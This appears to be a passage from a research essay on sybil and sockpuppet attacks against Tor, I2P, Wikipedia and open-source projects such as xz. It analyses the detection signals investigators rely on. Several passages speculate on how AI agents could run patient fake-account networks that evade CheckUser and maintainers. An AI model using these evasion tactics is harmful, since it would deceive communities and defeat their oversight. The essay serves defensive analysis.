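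Tor staff had seen signs of the group without recognising them. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022), the project's own account, describes how dozens of relays joined at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappeared. Staff noticed this in December 2020 but suspected a software bug. In September 2021 they removed some relays that seemed to share an owner but gave no contact details, and similar ones soon replaced them. In October, a tip from an anonymous user led them to KAX17. The post attributes the delay to poor tools, too few resources, and a lack of trust among the volunteers and staff who had to act together.

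When Tor removed roughly 600 non-exit relays, Koppen of the Tor Project wrote that there was no evidence they had been used to attack anyone, but that attacks from their position were possible.

On 20 November 2025, someone added about 900 relays that copied the names of established operators. *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20* (nusenu, 2025) reports that the victims included several of the largest operators. One volunteer who ran only five relays found six copies of one of them, each with contact details stolen from someone else. Nusenu urged operators to list their genuine relays on their own websites. This check can expose someone who impersonates a known operator, but it can't show that two previously unknown operators are the same person.

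Comparing these cases suggests that patience helped operators more than numbers did.

| Group | Relays | How they joined | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud relays, 2014 | 4,615 | Together | 10 hours |
| Copied names, 2025 | About 900 | Within a day | Under two days |
| PlanetLab research relays, 2010 | 595 | Together | 3 days |
| First group that redirected Bitcoin users, 2014–15 | 26 at its peak | Gradually, starting with two | About 8 months |
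| Relays that traced visitors to hidden sites, 2013–14 | 123 addresses at removal | In batches | About 9 months |
| KAX17, 2017–21 | Over 900 at its peak | In repeated additions | About 4 years |

The table can include only groups that somebody found. If slow networks are better at hiding, the real difference is larger than it appears here.

### The flood that hit I2P

I2P is an anonymity network in which nearly every user's computer also relays traffic for others. On 3 February 2026, users began reporting that tens of thousands of new machines had overwhelmed it. The machines belonged to Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of millions of devices such as TV boxes and digital picture frames. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Kimwolf's operators admitted to disrupting I2P by accident while trying to connect 700,000 devices. A researcher who tracks Kimwolf thinks they wanted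 a backup way to control the botnet that security companies couldn't easily shut down.

The 700,000 figure comes from the operators and counts attempted connections. Nobody has shown that so many succeeded. In messages reproduced in *Users Reporting Network Under Attack* (Chef K, 2026), developers mention 15,000 new machines on the first day. That was enough to cut one developer's success rate in building connections from 95% to 2%. I2P (2026) released a first set of countermeasures on 9 February, but two days later the network was still running at about half its normal capacity.

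Estimates of I2P's normal size vary almost fivefold. Its founder, Lance James, told KrebsOnSecurity that it had 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day, while the same article cites a Wikipedia figure of about 55,000. *Geographic Patterns in I2P Peer Selection* (Muntaka, Kropczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found 25,000 and 32,000 a day. A blog post, *I2P 2.11.0 Ships Post-Quantum Crypto After Botnet Siege* (2026), gives 72,653 for April 2025.

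These figures differ partly because they come from different years. I2P also has no central list of members like Tor's, and each computer sees only part of the network. Muntaka and colleagues' single monitoring machine identified just 327 others in three days. *Time will Tell*, by Wang, Ling and colleagues, gives the best-documented recent figure, about 45,000 computers a day. Its 15 collecting machines ran for more than eight months and saw 98% of the officially reported number. James's lower figure is hard to reconcile with that unless he was counting only some devices or the network had shrunk. If I2P had 45,000 computers, Kimwolf tried to add almost 16 times as many. The multiple would be about 10 on the highest estimate and 47 on the lowest.

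Kimwolf is a real example of Douceur's first result, with an r in the hundreds of thousands. Each fake member was a separate physical device, most likely on an ordinary home connection, so a limit of one identity per address would have stopped few of them. Testing whether newcomers could relay data might have worked better, because users reported that the new machines could not.

Automatic defences can also help attackers. In 2024, I2P switched off the parts of its Sybil detector that checked machines' addresses, because attackers were using those checks to worsen and prolong an attack.

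### What carries over to communities of people

Most of the signals that exposed fake relays came from shortcuts their operators took, such as copying settings, restarting machines together and adding relays on a schedule. People who run fake accounts take similar shortcuts when they work through all their accounts in one sitting or reuse a profile template. An AI agent could manage each relay or account separately for little extra money, so both kinds of signal will probably weaken.

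Tor relay operators take part in community discussions, which an attacker can imitate. Some early KAX17 relays listed an email address, and The Record reports that someone used the same address to join Tor's mailing list and argue against removing the group's relays. Tor has since tried to get to know its operators, because staff concluded that monitoring tools were not enough. Knowing operators worked as a safeguard partly because a relationship took time to fake. AI agents that can chat convincingly on a mailing list for a year weaken that safeguard, even in a network whose members are machines.

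In some ways communities of people are harder to protect than Tor. A relay has to keep supplying bandwidth to be useful to its operator, but an account costs almost nothing to keep unused for a year. Tor can retest every relay continually, whereas a project that demanded fresh proof of effort from everyone each month would lose honest volunteers who take breaks. Removing 600 contributors as a precaution would also be more harmful than removing 600 relays, because the project would lose people rather than bandwidth.

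The exitmap method may carry over best, because it examined how relays behaved and didn't need to know who ran them. It found groups that sybilhunter had missed, even though those groups had joined slowly and varied their settings. But the researchers controlled the test pages and knew exactly what an honest relay should return, whereas a maintainer reviewing a new feature has no correct version to compare it with.

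## How does Wikipedia find sockpuppets?

Like the exitmap researchers, Wikipedia's investigators start from behaviour. Editors who notice two accounts acting alike report them on a public page, and an administrator decides whether the same person probably runs both. Investigators usually check technical data about IP addresses and devices later, because Wikipedia's rules forbid searching those data without cause. This method has exposed networks of several hundred accounts. It works largely because people who run many accounts get careless, and AI agents with rented home connections could avoid many of their mistakes.

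### From suspicion to a block

Suppose an administrator blocks an account for repeatedly adding a misleading paragraph, and an hour later a new account adds it again. An editor who suspects that one person owns both accounts can open a case on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, under the name of the oldest account. Volunteers won't investigate unless the report includes "diffs", links that show exactly what an edit changed, and explains why they point to one person. Editors post evidence publicly, but email anything containing private information to the CheckUser team. Anyone who suspects an administrator writes to the Arbitration Committee instead.

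*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) lists the typical evidence: accounts that edit the same articles, vandalise them in similar ways, appear or edit at similar times, or vote the same way in disagreements. Wikipedia allows second accounts for honest purposes, so under its guide to filing sockpuppet investigations, the evidence must suggest both that the accounts are linked and that their owner is breaking the sockpuppetry policy.

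An administrator, or a volunteer clerk who helps run the cases, then compares the accounts' edits. The evidence only has to show that the accounts are probably connected. The administrator can decide based on behaviour alone or ask for a technical check. If the evidence is strong enough, the administrator blocks the sockpuppet indefinitely and decides separately what to do about the main account. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators should not block when in doubt, and should be especially careful with newcomers, whose honest mistakes can look like disruption.

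The wait for a technical check varies a lot. In mid-May 2024, Wikipedia's investigations page listed 30 cases waiting for one, the oldest from 6 February. Volunteers had completed another check within four hours of the report. They had also turned down requests for checks in 11 cases.

### What CheckUser shows

CheckUser can show which IP addresses an account has used and which other accounts have used the same addresses. By default, one search can cover a block of up to 65,536 addresses, according to the software's manual, MediaWiki's *Extension:CheckUser*. The tool also shows what each browser reports about itself and its device, such as the browser version, operating system and phone model. It hides some very common values because they do little to identify who is using the machine. Two accounts with the same unusual phone on the same home connection are a strong match, but two that share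 only a mobile company's address range could easily belong to strangers.

The software deletes these records after 90 days by default. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Data retention guidelines* set the same limit for several other kinds of data. If an administrator blocks an account in January and its owner returns in June, CheckUser no longer has the January address to compare with the new one. Investigators can then rely only on the public record of edits, which goes back much further.

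CheckUsers run a check only when there is clear behavioural evidence. They may not browse the data in the hope of finding something, which Wikipedians call "fishing". The software logs each check, and CheckUsers almost never publicly connect an account to an IP address. These rules protect privacy and make false accusations less likely.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 new accounts edit articles about an election and 20 of them are fake. A technical search matches 90% of the fakes to another account, but wrongly matches 5% of the honest newcomers, perhaps because they share a university network. Searching everyone would flag 18 fakes and 49 honest people. If editors first used behaviour to narrow the group to 40 accounts, including all 20 fakes, the same search would flag 18 fakes and one honest person.

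A sockpuppet network whose accounts never behave suspiciously may never get a technical check, even if they all share one IP address.

### Temporary accounts for unregistered editors

People can edit Wikipedia without registering, and until November 2025, English Wikipedia publicly displayed the IP addresses of people who did so. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* counts these addresses among the public records that make the site unusually easy for outsiders to investigate.

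Since 4 November 2025, Wikipedia has given unregistered editors temporary accounts. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, the site puts a cookie, a small identifying file, in the editor's browser and gives the account an automatic name. All edits from that browser then appear under the same name, even if the IP address changes. The account expires after 90 days, or earlier if the person clears the cookie. Wikipedia allows at most six new temporary accounts per IP address in 24 hours, created at least ten minutes apart.

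Administrators, CheckUsers and approved volunteers can still see the IP address behind a temporary account's edit for 90 days. The Foundation refined the rules the following month (Sifaoui 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*). People with access may use addresses only to investigate and stop abuse, and may not publicly link a temporary account to its address when explaining a block. Other editors can see only roughly how many temporary accounts are active in the same address range.

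Temporary accounts help investigators in one way, because a cookie can link edits by someone whose phone keeps switching networks. But far fewer people can now see when several unregistered editors share an address. The limit of six accounts applies to each address separately, so it does little against someone who rents hundreds of addresses. Temporary accounts are of little use to a patient network anyway, since they expire before they can earn much trust. An operator who wants administrator rights in two years needs registered accounts, whose addresses were never visible to the public.

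### Letting software choose whom to investigate

The Wikimedia Foundation has built a feature called "suggested investigations", which automatically flags suspicious accounts for CheckUsers to examine. The feature is meant to use the "numerous signals" of fraud and abuse that the Foundation's sites already produce, according to *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. CheckUsers can therefore start a check without anyone filing a public report.

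The feature is in use. Developers have marked the main project as finished but were still extending it in March 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Suggested Investigations* (2026) records a request to link each user's list of edits to any suggested case that includes that user. Izno (2025) asked in *Suggested investigations* for the tool to fill in the reason automatically when a CheckUser starts a check from a suggested case, and developers closed that request as resolved.

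It is harder to know how well the suggestions work. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Instrumentation for Suggested Investigations* describes a plan to measure how often CheckUsers return to the page, how many of them close at least one case a week, and what share of cases they close within 48 hours, but it contains no results. CheckUsers can also mark a suggestion as invalid, which would give a rough error rate. Developers keep some details of the feature private, presumably so that operators can't design their accounts around it, but this prevents outsiders from judging how many honest editors it flags.

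Software of this kind could find networks that no single editor would notice. A person watching one article might see a fake account make one harmless edit, while a program can compare thousands of accounts across the whole site. But a wider search will also produce more chance matches, as in the election example. The harm these cause depends largely on whether CheckUsers treat the software's suggestion as a reason to read the accounts' edits or as evidence in itself.

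### Networks of hundreds, and one of thirteen

Wikipedia's records list almost 28,000 "sockmasters", people who deceptively ran two or more accounts, according to Mantzarlis's *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (2026). That figure includes only those whom editors caught.

Two of the best-known networks existed to make money. In 2013, editors confirmed that over 300 accounts were connected with Wiki-PR, a company that sold Wikipedia editing to businesses. In 2015, in a case known as Orangemoody, they blocked 381 accounts that were secretly promoting brands.

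The size of these networks probably helped investigators, because each extra account gives the operator another chance to make a revealing mistake. Suppose each account independently has a 2% chance of exposing the network. A network of 13 accounts would have about a 23% chance of exposure, while one of 381 would almost certainly be exposed. If agents reduced the risk to 0.1% per account, the chance would fall to about 1% for the smaller network and 32% for the larger. These per-account risks are invented, but they suggest that careful agents could make even very large networks hard to find.

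A recent political case involved far fewer accounts. On 21 September 2026, an account called 4hgoat rewrote part of the article on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona. The account removed a description of Shah as a moderate and added material about a health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America, according to *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The changes matched the Republican campaign's portrayal of Shah, though that doesn't prove who ran the account.

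The rewrite stayed up in some form for about two and a half weeks, until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. People viewed the page about 10,800 times in that period. Administrators eventually blocked 13 accounts, including 4hgoat. Nine of them had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the midterm elections, mostly on candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win.

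Administrators linked some of the accounts through shared devices and locations. Others tried to restore text within minutes or hours after administrators blocked an earlier account for doing the same. A more patient operator could have avoided both mistakes, but the election left little time to wait, since a change to Shah's article was much less useful after the vote.

People who know about a deception sometimes reveal it. In January 2026, the journalist Claire Wilmot exposed what Mantzarlis describes as a decade-long effort by Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, to have a contractor deceptively edit Wikipedia for its clients. Portland told The Guardian that its policy is to strictly follow platforms' rules. Wilmot used Wikipedia's public records to check what human sources had said. A network of AI agents would need fewer employees and contractors, so fewer people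 could tell a journalist about it.

### How administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

On Croatian Wikipedia, much of the harm came from administrators, who have special powers. Car and Šobota (2025) studied how right-wing administrators there manipulated articles and distorted history. Their abstract, reprinted in *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), an issue of Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, describes "process manipulation" as well as false content. The administrators used the rules on neutrality and reliable sources to silence critics and impose a single ideological position. Car and Šobota call for better selection, monitoring and accountability of administrators.

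Sockpuppet investigators check whether several accounts have one owner. Their investigations aren't designed to catch a few real people with the same agenda, who can do as much damage if they have the power to delete articles, block editors who object and decide which complaints succeed.

An AI-run network could aim for the same position with only a few accounts, particularly on a small Wikipedia. In an opinion article in the same issue, Lodewijk, a long-standing Dutch editor, writes that a small site's whole community may be a handful of regulars. Three or four hard-working newcomers could become influential there without any of them looking unusual. Editors can usually appeal to an administrator, but if the administrators are the problem, somebody from outside the local community has to be able to remove them.

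### Fewer administrators to do the work

English Wikipedia has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, and not all of them are active, according to the researcher Ryan McGrady in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026). The number of contributors has stayed at around 40,000 since 2010, so there is now one administrator for about every 50 contributors, compared with one for about every 22 in 2011.

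Other large Wikipedias have similar trouble. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language editions from 2018 onwards. More than half gained administrators overall, but almost two-thirds of the highly active editions lost them.

Editors also have more AI-written material to deal with. Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025), in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away*, reported that the number of edits by accounts later blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days. At that pace, it would grow more than twelvefold in a year. Part of the rise may come from editors looking harder for such accounts, and people working alone may have made most of these edits. Even so, dealing with them leaves editors less time for complicated sockpuppet cases.

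McGrady's study suggests that volunteers have coped by using bots to block open proxies, which are servers that anyone can use to hide their own address. The bots block these servers before anyone has misused them to edit. The study covers more than 20 million entries in English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024, and most of the activity comes from a sharp increase in these automatic blocks since 2020.

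Setting those blocks aside, McGrady found that blocks had become longer and the stated reasons vaguer, with administrators using words like "disruption" more often. Vaguer reasons may make fake accounts easier to remove, since an administrator who blocks an account for disruption doesn't have to show who runs it. They also give an honest newcomer less to respond to in an appeal. McGrady concludes that volunteers are giving up some openness for efficiency and stability.

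### What rented home connections and AI agents would hide

Blocking proxies works best against servers in data centres. An operator can avoid those blocks by renting home connections from a service like NetNut. If an administrator blocks a rented address, the operator can move to another one, while the household at the blocked address may be unable to edit.

Addresses were already becoming less reliable for other reasons. In *Trust and Safety Product 1/2*, a talk on the Foundation's work against abuse, Dreamy Jazz explained that an address is less and less likely to identify one person for long. Blocking addresses therefore stops fewer abusers and hurts more honest people who share them. The Foundation wants to combine addresses with other information, such as an account's history and details of its requests to the site.

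Using AI agents for cheap labour affects more of the evidence than renting connections does. An operator who did both could weaken every common signal but not eliminate any.

| Signal | What the operator could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared address | The direct match, by giving each account its own home connection | Rental costs, and sudden moves between cities or providers |
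| Shared device | Matching browser data, by keeping each account's setup separate | The need to keep every invented device believable and consistent |
| Timing | Bursts of edits and identical working hours | Votes and deadlines that require several accounts to act in the same few days |
| Shared aim | Repeated wording and histories devoted to one subject | Several accounts that still support the same result |
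| Return after a block | An obvious replacement created minutes later | A later attempt to make the same change |

Evidence from shared addresses and devices would weaken most. The remaining clues are weak, because honest people also travel, use privacy services and buy new phones. Rental prices matter more to someone running 500 accounts than to someone running five. At the earlier estimate of $10 a month per account for addresses and devices, five accounts would cost $600 a year, which a company or political campaign could easily afford.

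Editors caught HermeneuticMind through its behaviour even though it used home internet connections, so hiding an address isn't enough to avoid detection. But more capable agents could answer warnings politely and write less conspicuously. Researchers are also trying to link accounts automatically by their writing style, but an agent can vary its style on request.

Waiting after a block would work against CheckUser because of the 90-day limit, but the delay can be a problem for the operator. If 4hgoat's replacements had waited three months, the election would have been over. Waiting is easier for a company that wants a flattering article about itself, since the article will be just as useful next year. An operator can also prepare several accounts in advance, so that an established account takes up the argument instead of a suspicious new one. Investigators could still notice that it argues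 for exactly what the blocked account argued for.

The shared aim is the hardest signal to remove because it is the reason for running the network, but agents can hide it among harmless edits. If the nine accounts in the 4hgoat case had made nine unrelated edits for every political one, they would have needed 1,467 extra edits. At ten minutes each, these would take a person about 245 hours, but an agent could make them for little money. A reader checking an account's history would then find mostly useful contributions.

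But the 163 political edits would still be there, on a small number of articles. Editors can start from those articles and look at everyone who has pushed them in the same direction, whatever else those accounts have done. However, real people with the same politics do this too. Shared aims can justify a closer look at the accounts and the text, but without a technical link they are weak evidence that the accounts have one owner. The administrator who restored the earlier wording on Shah's page needed much less evidence, because the text could be wrong for the article no matter who had written it.

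## How have fake contributors won trust in open-source projects?

The most successful known fake contributor won trust mainly by doing useful work. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with xz, a data-compression project that many Linux systems rely on, then used the access this earned to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Other accounts, probably sockpuppets, had pressed the project's tired maintainer to share control.

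### From first patch to commit access

Open-source projects have no common procedure for promoting contributors. Typically, a newcomer sends a small fix, a maintainer merges it, and larger changes follow. If the newcomer's work is reliable for months, the maintainers may offer commit access. The right to publish releases, the packaged versions that users install, often comes last. In a project with one active maintainer, that person makes these decisions alone.

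Maintainers rarely meet newcomers, so they judge them by their earlier merged work, their GitHub profiles, the popularity of their own projects, and how politely they take criticism. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, cite earlier research showing that trust in a contributor affects which changes projects accept and whom they give access to. One of their sources is *Committed to Trust* (2022), a study based on 27 interviews with project owners, maintainers and contributors.

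Holtgrave and colleagues showed that some of this evidence is easy to forge. Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, stores an author's name and email address with each commit (a saved change), but the contributor's computer supplies both. GitHub checks which account uploads a commit but credits the account whose email address matches the one in the commit. A dishonest user can make a bad change look like a trusted colleague's, list a famous programmer as a contributor to an unknown project, or take credit for old commits whose email address no GitHub account has claimed.

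The team examined 50,328 widely used projects and found about three million commits with no linked GitHub account. Some of the email addresses on those commits were at 4,107 domains that were no longer registered. The team also had recent upload records for 7,546 of the projects, and in 85.9% of those projects, at least one upload came from an account other than the credited author or committer. Most such uploads are innocent, since maintainers and bots often upload other people's work, but they make a forged credit hard to notice.

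A digital signature can show that the holder of a key approved a commit, but 95.4% of the people in the data had never signed a commit. When the team reported its findings in July 2024, GitHub confirmed that the demonstrations worked, but said that the features were working as intended and that it might make them stricter later.

These figures count exposed projects, not actual attacks. A forged history also has limited value, because maintainers usually read the code and run tests before merging it. Holtgrave and colleagues think reviewers should ideally ignore who wrote a change, but accept that volunteers seldom have time for such thorough reviews. The Jia Tan account had built a real history of contributions, so it didn't need to forge one.

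### How Jia Tan gained control of xz

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the takeover, largely from public emails and code records. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the xz mailing list a small file of editor settings, and a month later sent a fix for a build problem. Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, merged Jia Tan's first commit on 7 February 2022. These early patches look harmless in hindsight.

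The complaints began on 22 April 2022, when someone called Jigar Kumar wrote that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four other patches from Jia Tan. On 19 May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a bigger role.

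Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later, Ens replied that he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested handing over one of the two versions. On 29 June, 68 days after the first complaint, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

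Jia Tan had commit access by 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch. Collin published one more release in January 2023, and Jia Tan published the next in March. Jia Tan also arranged to receive error reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unexpected input.

In June 2023, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a change that made xz choose the fastest version of a function at startup. The backdoor later depended on this mechanism. In July, Jia Tan switched the mechanism off in OSS-Fuzz's tests, saying it conflicted with an error-checking tool. Either change could have been innocent. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service Jia Tan controlled.

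### The altered release and the slow logins

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in binary test files, which people can't read like ordinary source code. Compression projects often keep damaged files to check that their software handles them properly, and xz's notes had long listed many of its test files as having no readable source. On 24 February, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release package included a build instruction, missing from the public code, that put the hidden code into the finished library.

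The target was OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, whose library loaded xz. Systemd is the software that starts and supervises other programs. The backdoor could therefore replace a function that OpenSSH used to check login keys and let the attacker run commands without logging in.

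Two unrelated developments then threatened the plan. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd stop linking to xz, which would apparently have defeated the attack. On 4 March, memory errors in the new xz began to appear on Red Hat's versions of Linux. Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then changed the hidden files and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt the new version, and messages from several unknown email addresses supported the request. Debian did so two days later.

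Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had meanwhile noticed that remote logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. With the new xz, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Freund had also seen memory errors, and at first suspected that somebody had compromised Debian's package, but then traced the problem to xz's own releases. Freund (2024) published the findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release.

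### What is known about who did it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The evidence for the various claims about the attack differs a lot in strength.

| Claim | How well established | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Jia Tan account published the backdoor | Established | Public code and release records |
| The account's owner did it knowingly | Very likely | The account promoted false fixes on several mailing lists for weeks, so Freund thought a hijacked computer less likely |
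| Kumar and Ens were fake | Likely | Their email addresses appear nowhere else, even in leaked data |
| Hans Jansen worked with Jia Tan | Likely | Jansen wrote code the backdoor needed, then returned to promote the backdoored version |
| A government paid for the operation | Suspected | Fortune (2024) called it probable, but nobody has shown which government |
| One person ran all the accounts | Unknown | The public records fit one person or a team |

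The pressure campaign may have mattered less than people often assume. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May 2022, when Kumar had complained only once and Ens had just asked a polite question. An overworked maintainer with one capable helper might well have shared control anyway. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure worked, and the pressure probably did at least hurry the decision, though only Collin could say by how much.

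### Which checks failed

Code review missed the backdoor because its most important parts were in places that reviewers had little reason to examine. The Intercept (2024) describes it as buried deep in the test files. The altered build instruction was in the release package but not in the public source code, so finding it would have meant comparing the two and picking it out from many ordinary differences.

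Signatures didn't help either. Liguori (2024) pointed out in a reply to Freund's warning that the attacker clearly had the key used to sign xz's releases. A valid signature therefore confirmed only that the package came from the person the project had wrongly trusted.

A warning system is much less useful when the person causing the problem can close its reports. Automated tools detected memory errors caused by the backdoor, but Jia Tan was the maintainer responsible for explaining them and had an explanation ready. OSS-Fuzz had a similar weakness because its reports went to Jia Tan.

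Freund's investigation worked because it started from what the software did and didn't rely on anyone at xz. It also took luck, because Freund might never have noticed a faster backdoor. The normal delay before Linux distributions give new software to most users helped too, because by late March the two bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli similarly say that only luck and manual review stopped known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects.

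### The requests to JavaScript projects

On 15 April 2024, two open-source organisations warned that the xz attack was probably not an isolated case. Their alert, Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, described a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but had similar wording and overlapping GitHub-linked addresses. Whoever sent them urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical security flaws, without identifying any, and asked for maintainer status.

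The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff found a similar pattern in two other popular JavaScript projects, which it didn't host, and warned their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

These people had contributed little before asking for control, so they were much easier to refuse than Jia Tan. The alert doesn't establish who they were or whether they intended to add malicious code, but it suggests that somebody was trying the xz approach with pressure alone, without first putting in years of work.

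Ginn and Arasaratnam advised maintainers to be suspicious of strangers who endorse each other, of files that nobody can read, and of urgency that would shorten a review. They also told maintainers to notice when a conversation made them feel inadequate, because attackers can exploit a sense of duty. That advice fits Collin's case well. But honest users also complain about slow projects, and a maintainer who treated every impatient email as an attack would soon offend many of them.

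They also suggested periodically reviewing who has access and asking whether anyone has met those people at events or in meetings. An in-person meeting would be hard for a network of agents to fake, but it would also be hard to attend for an honest volunteer who can't afford to travel or wants to stay anonymous.

### The hypocrite commits experiment

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in 2020. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, explain that they looked for "immature vulnerabilities", places where only one condition for a security flaw was missing. They then wrote patches that changed fewer than five lines each, fixing a real but minor bug nearby while also supplying the missing condition.

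They emailed three such patches to kernel developers from an account that hid their identities. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers planned to reveal the problem immediately, ask the maintainer not to use the patch, and offer a correct one. They also studied 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs into Linux, to learn why reviewers miss such bugs.

Accounts of the results differ slightly. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and says that none got past review. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting the Linux news site LWN, counts five patches from two sockpuppet accounts, three of them with real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of the three, but not always because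 they had spotted the bug. Wu and Lu give their own warnings more of the credit for keeping the bugs out.

The experiment shows that a stranger using a false name can, with almost no effort, get experienced developers to consider a deliberately flawed patch. It doesn't show how often reviewers catch such flaws. Three patches are too few, because even if maintainers accepted half of all such patches, they would reject three in a row one time in eight. Rejecting a patch for a reason unrelated to its flaw also gives little assurance that they would reject the next one.

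### The objections and the ban

Security researchers objected as soon as they learned of the experiment. In their letter *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, sent to the conference that had accepted the paper, they argued that the team had experimented on human subjects, namely the developers. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process, not individuals. They had not consulted their university's ethics board beforehand, though it later gave them an exemption. They admitted that the study had wasted maintainers' time and apologised.

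Asking each reviewer for consent would have made the test unrealistic, because the reviewers would have known to look for flaws. One of the letter's writers said in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that research may go ahead without consent only in rare cases and under independent oversight. A project's leaders could do something similar by approving a test without telling the reviewers, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails.

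The ban came months later, over different patches. On 6 April 2021, people from the same university sent five patches that kernel developers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, assumed bad faith, called for an end to contributions from the whole university, and prepared to undo 190 of its earlier patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later accepted that the April patches were poor but sent in good faith.

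Developers then had to re-review the university's past contributions. David A. Wheeler, another commenter at LWN, noted that the board's report thanked 85 developers for this work. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux. The researchers apologised again and withdrew their paper, and the kernel developers kept the valid patches.

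Dealing with the aftermath took much more work than the experiment itself. Three bad patches led 85 people to re-examine years of work, even though the university was a known organisation that could answer questions. A project that discovered a hidden network would face the same kind of review without knowing which other contributors belonged to the network. Kroah-Hartman's mistake about the April patches also shows how quickly one deception can make maintainers see ordinary bad work as hostile.

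### How cheaply people buy GitHub stars

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers offer stars openly, usually in batches of 50 or 100. The researchers built StarScout, a program that searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of bought stars.

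StarScout looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else. It also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find this second pattern hard to avoid because they use the same accounts for many customers and have to deliver on time.

The search found about six million suspected fake stars. Some belonged to popular projects that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The team therefore kept only projects that had a month with more than 50 suspected stars, making up over half of that month's total, and whose suspected stars made up more than a tenth of their all-time total. That left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. At the peak, in July 2024, almost 17% of projects that gained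 at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign.

He and colleagues couldn't check whether any individual star was fake. StarScout detected 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. About 90% of all the projects it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most were flagged correctly. The results for accounts are less certain, since 57% of flagged accounts had disappeared, compared with 4% of a random sample.

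Most of the flagged projects were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. About 84% were active for less than ten days. The stars were probably cheap, since people bought them for such short-lived projects. For projects that wanted a lasting audience, fake stars helped for less than two months and then became a liability.

A buyer can inflate the star counts of a developer's own projects in the same way, so stars are weak evidence about a newcomer. Merged pull requests used to be better evidence. The accounts in He and colleagues' data rarely opened pull requests or wrote comments, which the team considered much harder to fake. But the data end in December 2024, before the first releases of the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of AI's effects on open source, dates those releases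 to February and May 2025.

### Which parts of the xz attack agents could do

The pressure on Collin took little work. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* lists only seven messages from Kumar and Ens in two months, and one person could have written them in an afternoon. Agents would save little time, but they could make the senders more convincing. Investigators suspect Kumar and Ens mainly because neither had any history elsewhere. An agent could spend a year filing sensible bug reports for other projects before complaining about xz.

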